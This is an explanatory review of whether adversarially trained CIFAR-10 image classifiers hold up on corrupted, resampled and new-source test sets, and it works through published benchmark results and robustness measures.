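# Does adversarial robustness carry over to common corruptions, resampled test sets and new image sources?

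## What counts as a robust model, and what counts as a shift?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Researchers train it on labelled examples and then measure its accuracy, the share of correct answers, on a test set of images not used in training. Much of the research on how classifiers fail uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Good networks classify more than 95% of the test images correctly.

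That figure holds for undisturbed images from the same collection. Accuracy can collapse when an attacker makes tiny changes to an image, chosen to mislead the classifier. It also falls, though less sharply, without an attacker when images are noisier than those in training or come from another source. Researchers have developed training methods to defend against attacks. Much of the evidence on whether those methods also help with the ordinary changes comes from three variants of the CIFAR-10 test set. CIFAR-10-C adds noise, blur and weather effects, CIFAR-10.1 is a new sample collected by the original procedure, and CINIC-10 adds images of the same classes from another source.

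### Attacks, norms and radii

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong, although the correct label has not changed. To make "slightly" exact, researchers measure the change with a norm. A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), which they scale to lie between 0 and 1. Write $x$ for that list and $\delta$ for the list of changes. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value:

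$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}\qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

The attacker may choose any $\delta$ whose norm is at most a radius $\varepsilon$ (epsilon). On CIFAR-10 the usual radii are 8/255 in the L-infinity norm and 0.5 in the L2 norm. The 255 is there because image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted both radii for its public leaderboard of robust classifiers.

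Each of these two settings permits changes that the other forbids, so a robustness score at 8/255 and a score at 0.5 are not on the same scale. Under the L-infinity limit, an attacker can change all 3,072 values by up to eight steps out of 255. Under the L2 limit, the attacker can change one value by half its full range and leave the rest alone, or spread the change evenly, which allows only about 2.3 steps per value. A change that uses the full L-infinity allowance on every value has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit.

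Researchers choose the radii small enough that no permitted change should alter the true label. Croce and colleagues consider resistance to such small changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Rotations, colour shifts and most real image damage lie far outside these limits.

### Adversarial training

The most successful defence is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out as a problem with two nested parts:

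$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label, $D$ for the distribution of images, and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the loss most on a given image. The trainer then looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that worst change, which is the outer minimum. Ordinary training has the same form with $\delta$ fixed at zero.

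Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so people approximate the solution with projected gradient descent. For one image, the procedure is as follows.

1. Start at the image itself, or at a random point within the radius around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. For each value it gives the direction of change that raises the loss, and how steeply.
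3. Take a small step of size $\alpha$ uphill. In the L-infinity norm, every value moves by $\alpha$ up or down according to the sign of its gradient. In the L2 norm, the image as a whole moves a distance $\alpha$ along the gradient.
4. Project the result back into the permitted region. In the L-infinity norm this means cutting each value's total change back to at most $\varepsilon$. In the L2 norm it means shrinking the whole change until its length is $\varepsilon$. Values must also stay between 0 and 1.
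5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

For the L-infinity norm, one round reads

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection. An older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of the full size $\varepsilon$.

The trainer then updates the weights as usual, but on the altered images instead of the originals, and repeats the attack against the updated network for the next batch. A ten-round attack adds ten gradient computations to every weight update, so adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training.

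Climbing uphill in small steps finds a local peak of the loss, but there might be a higher one elsewhere within the radius. To check how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points for each of five images from CIFAR-10 and from the handwritten-digit set MNIST. It reached many different peaks, but their heights were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not find much higher peaks, so a network trained against this attack should withstand those too. Their CIFAR-10 network was still 46% accurate against the strongest attacks they tried. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to resist attacks than to classify undisturbed images.

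### Which models count as robust

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every permitted change. Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable even for networks with a single layer, so evaluators run attacks and measure the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might cause more errors.

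A weak attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is, and this has happened often. One cause is a vanishing loss gradient. If a network's raw outputs are very large, its probability for the correct class rounds to exactly 1, the gradient rounds to zero, and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that, for one published CIFAR-10 defence, dividing the outputs by a constant made the attack work again without changing any of the model's decisions. A badly chosen step size can also weaken an attack.

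Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size and use different losses, the third searches for the smallest change that flips the decision, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers, it lowered the robust accuracy of 13 of them by more than 10%. The result is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy. For one model whose developers had reported 52.4%, AutoAttack measured 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues lowered that to 7.40% by restarting Square Attack 30 times.

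Some defences obstruct the usual attacks without making the classifier robust, so RobustBench admits only classifiers that have generally non-zero gradients, contain no randomness and run no optimisation while classifying. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of attacks on shifted images, applies the same conditions. In most of the evidence, therefore, "robust model" means a deterministic network, usually produced by some form of adversarial training, with a substantial AutoAttack score or its equivalent at one of the two usual radii. "Standard model" means a network trained without any such method.

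The standard model in RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.00% at the L2 radius of 0.5. The best L2 model on the leaderboard in 2021 reached 95.74% clean and 82.32% robust accuracy, so it was no less accurate than the standard model on clean images. At the L-infinity radius of 8/255, the leader had 66.56% robust accuracy but only 92.23% clean accuracy, and every highly robust model had visibly lower clean accuracy than the standard one. Li and colleagues later listed a system built from two networks that reached 95.2% clean and 69.5% robust accuracy, but most L-infinity models in their table still have clean accuracies between 83% and 94%. Many robust models are thus less accurate than standard ones even before any shift, which complicates every comparison on shifted images.

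### CIFAR-10-C: damaged images

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, designed 15 kinds of synthetic damage, chiefly for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and supplied CIFAR-10-C as a smaller companion. They arranged the corruptions in four groups:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
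| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption comes in five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the 10,000-image test set. The usual score is the unweighted average accuracy across all 75.

Common corruptions involve no attacker. A program applies the same kind of fog whichever classifier will see the image, so the score measures average damage, while robust accuracy measures the worst case. The corruptions are also easy to see, whereas a permitted adversarial change is nearly invisible. A model could in principle do well on one measure and badly on the other.

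CIFAR-10-C uses the same photographs and labels as the original test set, so any loss of accuracy comes from the corruption alone. However, the corruptions are artificial and may differ from what real cameras and weather produce. A standard model's accuracy may fall only a little under mild brightening and a great deal under heavy noise, so there is no single typical loss. An average over the 75 conditions can also hide gains on some conditions and losses on others.

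Studies count and group the corruptions differently, which matters when comparing their results. Hendrycks and Dietterich made one extra corruption per group for development. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which studies how accuracy on one test set relates to accuracy on another, counts all 19. Li and colleagues use only the 15 test corruptions but place brightness in the digital group. The benchmark's designers asked researchers not to train on the test corruptions, because testing a network on a type of damage it has trained on doesn't measure how it handles unfamiliar damage.

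### CIFAR-10.1: the same recipe, new images

CIFAR-10.1 tests resampling shift, the change that arises when someone collects a test set again by the same procedure. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built it from Tiny Images, the same source as CIFAR-10. Tiny Images is a collection of 80 million small pictures gathered by typing about 75,000 nouns into search engines.

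They first traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its search word and listed the 25 most common words for each class. Surprisingly, the most common word in the airplane class was "stealth bomber". One author then followed the original labelling instructions to pick about 9,000 unused candidates, and another removed any that seemed unclear or broke the rules. They sampled about 2,000 of the remaining images, matching CIFAR-10's proportions of search words, and removed near-duplicates of any CIFAR-10 image. They ran no classifier on the new images until the set was complete.

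Even so, accuracy fell. ResNet and VGG networks, two widely used designs, went from about 93% to about 85%. In a larger follow-up, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, found losses between 3 and 15 points, with the best model going from 98.4% to 95.5%. A straight line describes the pattern well:

$$\text{new accuracy}\approx 1.69\times\text{original accuracy}-72.7\%$$

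For a ResNet with 93.5% on the original test set the line gives 85.3%, and the measured value was 85.2%.

To find the cause, the follow-up splits the difference in error rates into three terms. Let $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ be a model's error rates on the old and new test sets, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ its error rates on the full populations behind them:

$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_D)+(L_D-L_{D'})+(L_{D'}-L_{S'})$$

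The last term is random sampling error, which is too small to explain a loss of eight points. The first term reflects overuse of the old test set. After years of tuning against the same 10,000 images, researchers might have fitted their models to those images in particular. That would hurt the newest models most, since they had inherited the most tuning, but they lost the least accuracy. This leaves the middle term, a real difference between the populations. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images are slightly harder, despite the care taken to match them to the old ones.

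The small size of CIFAR-10.1 limits what it can show. For a model that classifies a share $p$ of $n$ images correctly, the 95% interval is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times 0.15}{2000}}\approx\pm 1.6\text{ points}$$

at 85% accuracy on 2,000 images. The true figure could thus lie anywhere from 83.4% to 86.6%. On 10,000 images the margin would be 0.7 points.

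Comparisons between two models are a little more precise, because both see the same images and only those that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference. If there are 200 such images, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.4 points. Recht and colleagues report that adding Cutout, which blanks out a square in each training image, raised one network's accuracy by 0.12 points on the original test set and by about 1.5 points on CIFAR-10.1. A single gain of 1.5 points is suggestive at best, and the same caution applies to any robust model that beats other models on CIFAR-10.1 by a point or so.

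### CINIC-10: another source, with CIFAR-10 mixed in

Source shift occurs when images of the same classes come from a different collection. In *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10*, Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues (2018) took 210,000 ImageNet pictures, 21,000 for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. They added all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images and split the total equally into training, validation and test sets.

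When a CIFAR-10 model is evaluated on the CINIC-10 test set, only the 70,000 images from ImageNet test a change of source. The other 20,000 images come from CIFAR-10. Half of them are from the original training set, so the model has already seen them, and the other half are the entire original test set, which involves no shift.

Suppose a model scores 70% on the ImageNet pictures, 95% on the CIFAR-10 test images and 100% on the training images it has memorized. Its score on the full set is then 76.1%, which overstates its accuracy on the ImageNet pictures by about six points. Because the CIFAR-10 test images make up one ninth of the full set, they also make accuracy on the new images look more closely related to CIFAR-10 accuracy than it is.

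For this reason, Miller and colleagues keep only the 70,000 ImageNet images. Li and colleagues do the same, then sample 10,000 of them at random to save computing time. Croce and colleagues do not specify which images they used, so their CINIC-10 figures may not be directly comparable with those of the other two groups.

Darlow and colleagues describe the ImageNet images in CINIC-10 as noisier than those in CIFAR-10, not always cropped or centred on the object, and sometimes doubtful in content. For example, the deer class includes cows and goats. Some of the accuracy lost on CINIC-10 is therefore due to poor labels, and no training method could recover it. Darlow and colleagues also report error rates, such as 9.73% for ResNet-18, but these do not measure source shift because the networks were trained on CINIC-10 itself.

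### Effective and relative robustness

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues argue that accuracy on shifted images reflects both how good a model is in general and how well it copes with the shift. In their example, one model scores 80% on the original test set and 75% on a shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted images, but it loses 14 points where the first loses 5. The paper proposes two measures to separate general accuracy from robustness to the shift.

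Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on the shifted test set beyond what its original accuracy predicts. Let $\mathrm{acc}_1$ be accuracy on the original test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ accuracy on the shifted one. Fit a curve $\beta$ through the results of many standard models, so that $\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1)$ is the shifted accuracy one would expect. Then

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

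Relative robustness compares a model $f'$ with the same model $f$ trained without the robustness method:

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

The CIFAR-10.1 line can serve as $\beta$ to illustrate the difference. It predicts 62.5% for the model that starts at 80%, so that model's effective robustness is +12.5 points. It predicts 79.4% for the model that starts at 90%, whose effective robustness is therefore −3.4 points. If the first model is the adversarially trained version of the second, its relative robustness is 75 − 76 = −1 point. The training would then have raised effective robustness by 15.9 points, but a user who cares only about accuracy on the new images would be slightly worse off. Taori and colleagues therefore want a useful method to score above zero on both measures, which few of the ImageNet models they tested did.

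Effective robustness depends on how well a fitted curve predicts the accuracy of standard models. Miller and colleagues tested this for CIFAR-10 models, after stretching the accuracy scale near 0% and 100% so that a straight line could fit. The line explained 99.5% of the variation on CIFAR-10.1 across 1,060 models, 99.1% on the ImageNet part of CINIC-10 across 949 models, and 99.0% under fog. Under Gaussian noise, the models did not follow a line closely, and those with equal original accuracy could differ widely. When standard models follow no line, there is no expected accuracy to exceed, so relative robustness is the safer measure for some corruptions.

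The choice of comparison models matters too. Many L-infinity robust models have clean accuracies between 80% and 90%, and few current standard networks fall in that range. In the CIFAR-10.1 study, the standard models at that level were an early convolutional network (88.5%) and a method built on random features (85.6%). A robust network can do better than those two and still do worse than the modern standard network a user would otherwise choose. The comparison is still not arbitrary, because Miller and colleagues found that old and new methods lie on the same line.

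### Accuracy under shift and resistance under shift

Both measures as defined concern clean accuracy. With $D'$ for the distribution of shifted images, it is the probability that the model is right when nobody attacks:

$$P_{(x,y)\sim D'}\big[f(x)=y\big]$$

Robust accuracy under shift is the probability that it stays right whatever the attacker does within the radius:

$$P_{(x,y)\sim D'}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for all }\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\big]$$

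Here, the limit on the attacker's change is measured from the shifted image. A foggy picture may already lie far outside the allowed radius around its clear original, and the attacker then makes a tiny change to the foggy picture.

Clean accuracy and robust accuracy can change by different amounts under the same shift. In Li and colleagues' table, one model has the highest robust accuracy on the original test set. Under their mixture of corruptions and new test sets, its clean accuracy falls from 93.2% to 76.0% and its robust accuracy falls from 70.7% to 44.4%. It keeps about four fifths of its clean accuracy and under two thirds of its robust accuracy.

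Clean accuracy and robust accuracy also need different comparisons. A robust model's clean accuracy is best compared with that of a standard model, which may well be higher. A standard model's robust accuracy is zero with or without a shift, so it is more informative to compare a robust model's robust accuracy with its own score on the original images. Measuring robust accuracy takes a lot of computing time. AutoAttack needed 11.8 hours on one graphics processor for a mid-sized L-infinity model on the original CIFAR-10 test set, and Li and colleagues evaluate each model under 80 conditions. So they use a different attack, which is about 32 times faster and whose results on unshifted images differ from AutoAttack's by 0.16 points on average.

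## How do published robust models fare on the three shifted test sets?

RobustBench ranks classifiers and offers many of them for download. Croce and colleagues used this collection to see how robust models behave under shift. For CIFAR-10, it held 39 models trained to resist L-infinity attacks, 17 trained to resist L2 attacks and seven trained to resist common corruptions. All were variants of ResNet or WideResNet, which has wider layers. Croce and colleagues measured the models' clean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10, with a standard WideResNet for comparison. They then ran AutoAttack against the L-infinity and L2 models on the same three test sets, at the usual radii.

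On all three sets, models with higher robust accuracy on the original test images tended to have higher clean accuracy on the shifted ones. On CIFAR-10-C, robust models often did much better than the standard model, and the L2 models did best. The models that best withstood attacks on the original images also best withstood them on the shifted images.

Croce and colleagues write that robustness "is maintained" under shift, but this is truer of the models' ranking than of their scores. When Li and colleagues attacked many of the same models under a wider mixture of shifts, the robust accuracy of RobustBench's leading L2 model of 2021 fell from 82.4% to 57.9%.

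### Accuracy on damaged images

Croce and colleagues show their CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10 results only as plots, but they list CIFAR-10-C scores for individual models. The RobustBench website had added several more by August 2025. The most informative entries come from two training recipes, one from Gowal and colleagues in 2020 and one from Rebuffi and colleagues in 2021. Each recipe has an L-infinity and an L2 version, and all the versions use the same large network, WideResNet-70-16.

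| Model | Norm | Extra training images | Original test set (%) | CIFAR-10-C (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | no | 94.8 | 73.5 | 21.3 |
| Gowal | L-infinity | no | 85.3 | 76.4 | 8.9 |
| Gowal | L2 | no | 90.9 | 84.9 | 6.0 |
| Gowal | L-infinity | yes | 91.1 | 81.8 | 9.3 |
| Gowal | L2 | yes | 94.7 | 87.7 | 7.1 |
| Rebuffi | L-infinity | yes | 92.2 | 82.8 | 9.4 |
| Rebuffi | L2 | yes | 95.7 | 88.2 | 7.5 |

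(For the last model, the RobustBench paper prints both 92.23% and 95.74% as the accuracy on the original test set. The website has 95.74%.)

All six robust models beat the standard one on CIFAR-10-C, by 2.9 to 14.8 points. The L-infinity models lose almost the same number of points whether their accuracy on the original images is high or low. Two more L-infinity models on the website, both smaller networks, lose 8.5 and 8.6 points. An L-infinity model's lead over the standard one therefore depends mainly on its accuracy on the original images. If it loses nine points, it needs about 82.5% on those images to match the standard model on CIFAR-10-C.

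The L2 models start with higher accuracy than their L-infinity counterparts and lose less of it under shift. They lead by 5.4 to 8.5 points on CIFAR-10-C, but nearly two thirds of each lead is already present on the original test set. Part of the L2 advantage may therefore arise because training at the usual L2 radius reduces clean accuracy less.

However, this standard model is easy to beat. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each training image, reaches 88.8% on CIFAR-10-C, slightly more than the best L2 model, with a much smaller network and no extra images. The two leading entries on the website reach 92.8%, and neither was trained against L2 or L-infinity attacks. Even simply adding Gaussian noise to half of each training batch gives 85.0% on a small ResNet, though this score overstates the model's general robustness to corruptions because Gaussian noise is one of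 the test corruptions.

The only adversarially robust model in the ImageNet corruption ranking of Croce and colleagues classifies 34.6% of the corrupted images correctly, compared with 38.1% for a standard ResNet-50. On uncorrupted images the two score 68.5% and 76.5%, so corruption roughly halves the accuracy of both. The robust model scores lower on corrupted images because it is less accurate to begin with.

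### Accuracy on new photographs

For CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10, the published tables allow only an indirect estimate. Li and colleagues report one accuracy figure per model, $A$, which gives equal weight to two averages:

$$A=\tfrac12(C+N)$$

$C$ is the accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, $N$ is the mean accuracy on four sets of new images, and $A$ is the mean of $C$ and $N$. The four sets are CIFAR-10.1, the ImageNet part of CINIC-10, CIFAR-10.2 (another sample from Tiny Images) and CIFAR-10-R (artistic renditions of the objects). RobustBench lists $C$ for some of the same models, which gives $N=2A-C$ for those models.

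This gives $2\times 79.9-88.2=71.6\%$ for the L2 version of the Rebuffi recipe and 67.0% for the L-infinity version. Both models lose about 25 points from their original accuracy, far more than on CIFAR-10-C. The artistic images lower the average, so the losses on CIFAR-10.1 alone are smaller.

In this table, Li and colleagues omit the standard model but include one trained for corruptions, which has only 0.16% robust accuracy at the L-infinity radius. On the original test set, it scores 94.75% and the L2 Gowal model with extra images scores 94.74%. On the new images, it scores 71.2% and the L2 model scores 69.9%. One pair of models is weak evidence, especially since the two differ in much besides robustness, but the L2 model shows no sign here of the large advantage that such models have over the standard one on CIFAR-10-C.

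### Why the correlation does not isolate robustness

Croce and colleagues note that models with higher robust accuracy often have higher clean accuracy too. Because general accuracy carries over to shifted images, the correlation they report could arise even if robustness contributed nothing.

Extra training data has the same effect. When Gowal and colleagues added images to their L-infinity recipe, with the same network design, robust accuracy rose from 57.1% to 65.9%, clean accuracy on the original test set from 85.3% to 91.1%, and accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 76.4% to 81.8%. The extra images may have caused all three gains, although a plot of these two models would suggest that robustness helps with corruptions. Thirteen of the 39 L-infinity models used such data, and all thirteen are among the 23 most robust. Several of the remaining models used synthetic images.

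The robust models in the table above are also larger, with about 267 million weights, while the standard model, a WideResNet-28-10, has about 36 million. Most of the robust models were also trained on more data than the standard model.

Li and colleagues tested a much larger and more varied collection of models and found that robust accuracy on the original test set only weakly predicts clean accuracy under shift. Among their L-infinity models, robust accuracy explains 16% of the variation in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, 15% on CINIC-10 and 18% on the corruptions. Clean accuracy on the original test set explains 97% or 98% in each case.

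For example, one model in their table has a robust accuracy of 66.2% and another only 59.8%, but the second is 0.95 points more accurate on the original images. It is also 0.89 points more accurate on average over the shifts, so its much lower robustness makes no visible difference there.

The OODRobustBench website also criticizes the earlier analysis as too narrow. According to the site, a linear trend among 39 ResNets and WideResNets on three shifts is unsurprising and does not reliably predict how other models will do. A fairer test of robustness itself would compare the same network trained on the same data with and without attacks.

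### Vision transformers with their own standard model

Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) come closer to such a test in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*. They started with ViT-B, a vision transformer with 85 million weights, pretrained on ImageNet. It divides an image into patches and computes how each patch relates to the others. They used three methods to train it on CIFAR-10 against L-infinity attacks of radius 8/255. Full training updates every weight. LoRA keeps the existing weights fixed and trains small added matrices. The new sparse method first makes one pass over the training set to find the weights with the largest gradients under attack, then updates only those, 3.6% of the total.

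| Version of ViT-B | Original test set (%) | CIFAR-10-C (%) | CIFAR-10.1 (%) | CINIC-10, ImageNet part (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.3 | 86.8 | not reported | not reported |
| Full adversarial training | 85.0 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 60.1 |
| LoRA | 79.5 | 70.7 | 66.5 | 56.5 |
| Sparse | 82.6 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 58.8 |

On CIFAR-10-C, where the comparison includes the standard model, that model beats every robust version. Full adversarial training lowers accuracy by 11.2 points on the original images and 10.7 points on the corrupted ones, so its relative robustness is clearly negative. The gap narrows as the corruption gets more severe. At the highest severity, on a sample of 1,000 images per corruption, the standard model scores 77.0% and the fully trained robust one 69.6%. Wang and colleagues found the same ranking on corrupted versions of two harder datasets. The standard model leads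 full adversarial training by 68.5% to 52.9% on CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes, and by 51.8% to 28.0% on Tiny-ImageNet-C, which has 200.

The robust models in this study behave like those in RobustBench, although the two sets of results seem to contradict each other. The three robust transformers lose between 8.6 and 8.9 points on CIFAR-10-C, as the L-infinity WideResNets do. The standard models differ more, with the WideResNet losing 21.3 points and the transformer only 9.5. Pretraining on ImageNet or the architecture may have made the transformer less sensitive to corruption, but this comparison cannot separate the two. Whether a robust model looks better or worse can therefore depend on the standard model chosen for comparison, since the fully trained robust transformer would beat RobustBench's standard model by 2.7 points but trails its own standard version by 10.7.

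Studies that compare robust models only with one another leave this question open. For example, *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) compares only adversarially trained models. It reports that its training method raises average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 0.57%, with a gain at every severity, and that ordinary adversarial training ranks second.

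Wang and colleagues give no result for a standard model on CIFAR-10.1 or CINIC-10 either. On the line that Recht and colleagues fitted to earlier models, a standard model with 96.3% accuracy on the original test set would score about 90% on CIFAR-10.1. If the transformer follows that line, full adversarial training lowers its accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 by about 17 points. The CINIC-10 figures need more caution because those images come from ImageNet, on which the network was pretrained. Some of them may have been in its pretraining data, and even the others are more similar to what it was trained on than they would be for a network trained only on CIFAR-10.

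Wang and colleagues also attacked the transformers on the shifted images, using 20 rounds of projected gradient descent, a weaker test than AutoAttack. Full training gave higher robust accuracy than LoRA on the original test set, 43.6% against 41.6%. LoRA did better under every shift, with 27.1% against 25.1% on CIFAR-10.1, 23.3% against 22.5% on CINIC-10, and 26.8% against 25.2% on the most severe corruptions. The differences are small, and chance alone could produce a gap of this size on the 2,000 images of CIFAR-10.1, but LoRA led in all three cases. The broad agreement in ranking that Croce and colleagues observed across dozens of models is thus a poor guide to choosing between two with similar scores. Of the three robust versions, full training had the highest clean accuracy and the lowest robust accuracy on every shifted set.

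## How much does adversarial training help against common corruptions?

Results for published models are mixed, and earlier studies also disagreed. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested the robust CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained at an L-infinity radius of 8/255 and released. It scored 80.9% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 76.3% for a standard WideResNet-28-10. Ford and colleagues had expected a gain, arguing that adversarial examples and errors on noisy images have the same source, so a method that reduces one should also reduce the other.

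Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found the opposite on ImageNet-C, the ImageNet version of the benchmark. They compared two robust networks trained by other groups with standard networks of the same or nearly the same design. The robust ResNet-50 scored 29.1% and the standard one 39.2%. The robust ResNet-152 scored 35.0% and the standard one 45.0%.

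Hendrycks and Dietterich earlier reported a gain on Tiny ImageNet-C from adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar outputs for an image and its attacked copy. As Rusak and colleagues point out, later work found that this method does not make networks more resistant to attack, so the gain is weak evidence on whether adversarial robustness carries over to common corruptions.

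Most of the gain that Ford and colleagues measured came from three kinds of noise and from frosted-glass blur, where the robust network's accuracy was 15 to 29 points higher than the standard network's. On the other eleven corruptions, the robust network averaged 81.9% and the standard network 83.4%. Overall, the robust network did better on eight of the 15 corruptions and worse on seven. Their average leaves out Gaussian noise and frost and includes two of CIFAR-10-C's extra corruptions instead, so it is not directly comparable with other CIFAR-10-C scores.

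Two things complicate the ImageNet comparison. First, the robust ResNet-50 was much less accurate than the standard one even on undamaged images (60.5% against 75.2%), a larger gap than on the corrupted images. Second, the ImageNet-C files contain JPEG compression on top of each corruption, which CIFAR-10-C does not, and this compression can greatly affect results on noise. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network with Gaussian noise, and it classified 57% of the images correctly when they added the most severe Gaussian noise themselves, but only 10% on the published files with the same noise. Rusak and colleagues used the published files, and their robust ResNet-50 did worse than the standard one on all three kinds of noise, the corruptions on which robust CIFAR-10 networks gain most.

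On MNIST, the two groups agree that robust networks do worse than standard ones. In Ford and colleagues' test, a robust network was 78.2% accurate under Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for a standard one. They consider this a special case because MNIST digits are black and white, so a network can resist small changes by rounding each pixel to black or white. Rounding does not help against large random noise.

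### One network trained at many radii

The two sides had tested different networks on different datasets, and neither had varied the radius. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, varied it, training the same small network, a ResNet-18, at L-infinity radii from 0.1/255 to 16/255 and L2 radii from 0.01 to 1. Apart from the attacks, they altered the training images only by random flips and crops, so nothing in training resembled the test corruptions.

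At small radii, training used a single-step attack, which raised the training time from 0.8 to only 1.3 hours. At larger radii, single-step training can produce a network that resists only that attack, so training at 8/255 used ten steps.

| Training of ResNet-18 | Original test set (%) | CIFAR-10-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1 | 74.6 |
| L-infinity, 1/255 | 93.3 | 82.7 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | not reported | 73.8 |
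| L2, 0.1 | 93.6 | 83.4 |
| L2, 0.5 | not reported | 79.4 |
| L2, 1.0 | not reported | 73.7 |

Adversarial training with an L-infinity radius of 1/255 lowers accuracy by 1.8 points on the original images but raises it by 8.1 points on the corrupted ones, which removes about a third of the standard network's errors there. At the usual radius of 8/255, the adversarially trained network does slightly worse than the standard one. A researcher who tested only the usual radius would therefore have concluded that adversarial training does not help.

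The radius matters less in the L2 norm. Every radius that Kireev and colleagues tried between 0.08 and 0.2 gives an accuracy between 82.9% and 83.4%, and the usual radius of 0.5 still keeps more than half of the gain. Even a radius of 0.01 raises accuracy to 78.2%. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image, moves each colour value by less than a twentieth of one step on the 0–255 scale.

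The gain also appears in a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, where accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rises from 75.6% to 84.8% with L-infinity training and 85.5% with L2 training, each at its best radius. Ford and colleagues found a gain at 8/255 with a network of this size, but Kireev and colleagues found a small loss with ResNet-18 and attribute the difference to the network and the training settings.

### Why a larger radius loses the gain

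Accuracy on corrupted images is equal to accuracy on the original images minus the loss that the corruption causes:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{corrupted}}=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{original}}-\text{loss}$$

Training at a larger radius lowers both the original accuracy and the accuracy lost to corruption. It helps only while the loss falls faster than the original accuracy. Kireev and colleagues attribute the failure at 8/255 to the drop in original accuracy.

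A second sweep lets us separate the two terms. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) trained a ResNet-18 at each L-infinity radius from 1/255 to 12/255, in steps of 1/255. The table shows some of the results in percent. Averages are over all 19 corruptions, and the loss was calculated before rounding.

| Radius | Original test set | CIFAR-10-C | Loss (points) | Gaussian noise | Frosted glass | JPEG | Frost |
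|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6 | 66.0 | 19.6 | 51.3 | 46.5 | 72.0 | 67.5 |
| 1/255 | 92.3 | 81.8 | 10.5 | 80.6 | 75.5 | 88.9 | 85.8 |
| 2/255 | 91.8 | 82.0 | 9.8 | 84.1 | 79.5 | 89.1 | 84.9 |
| 3/255 | 90.2 | 81.3 | 8.9 | 84.6 | 80.4 | 88.0 | 82.7 |
| 4/255 | 89.1 | 80.2 | 8.9 | 83.8 | 80.5 | 86.7 | 80.9 |
| 6/255 | 86.4 | 77.8 | 8.5 | 81.6 | 79.6 | 84.3 | 77.0 |
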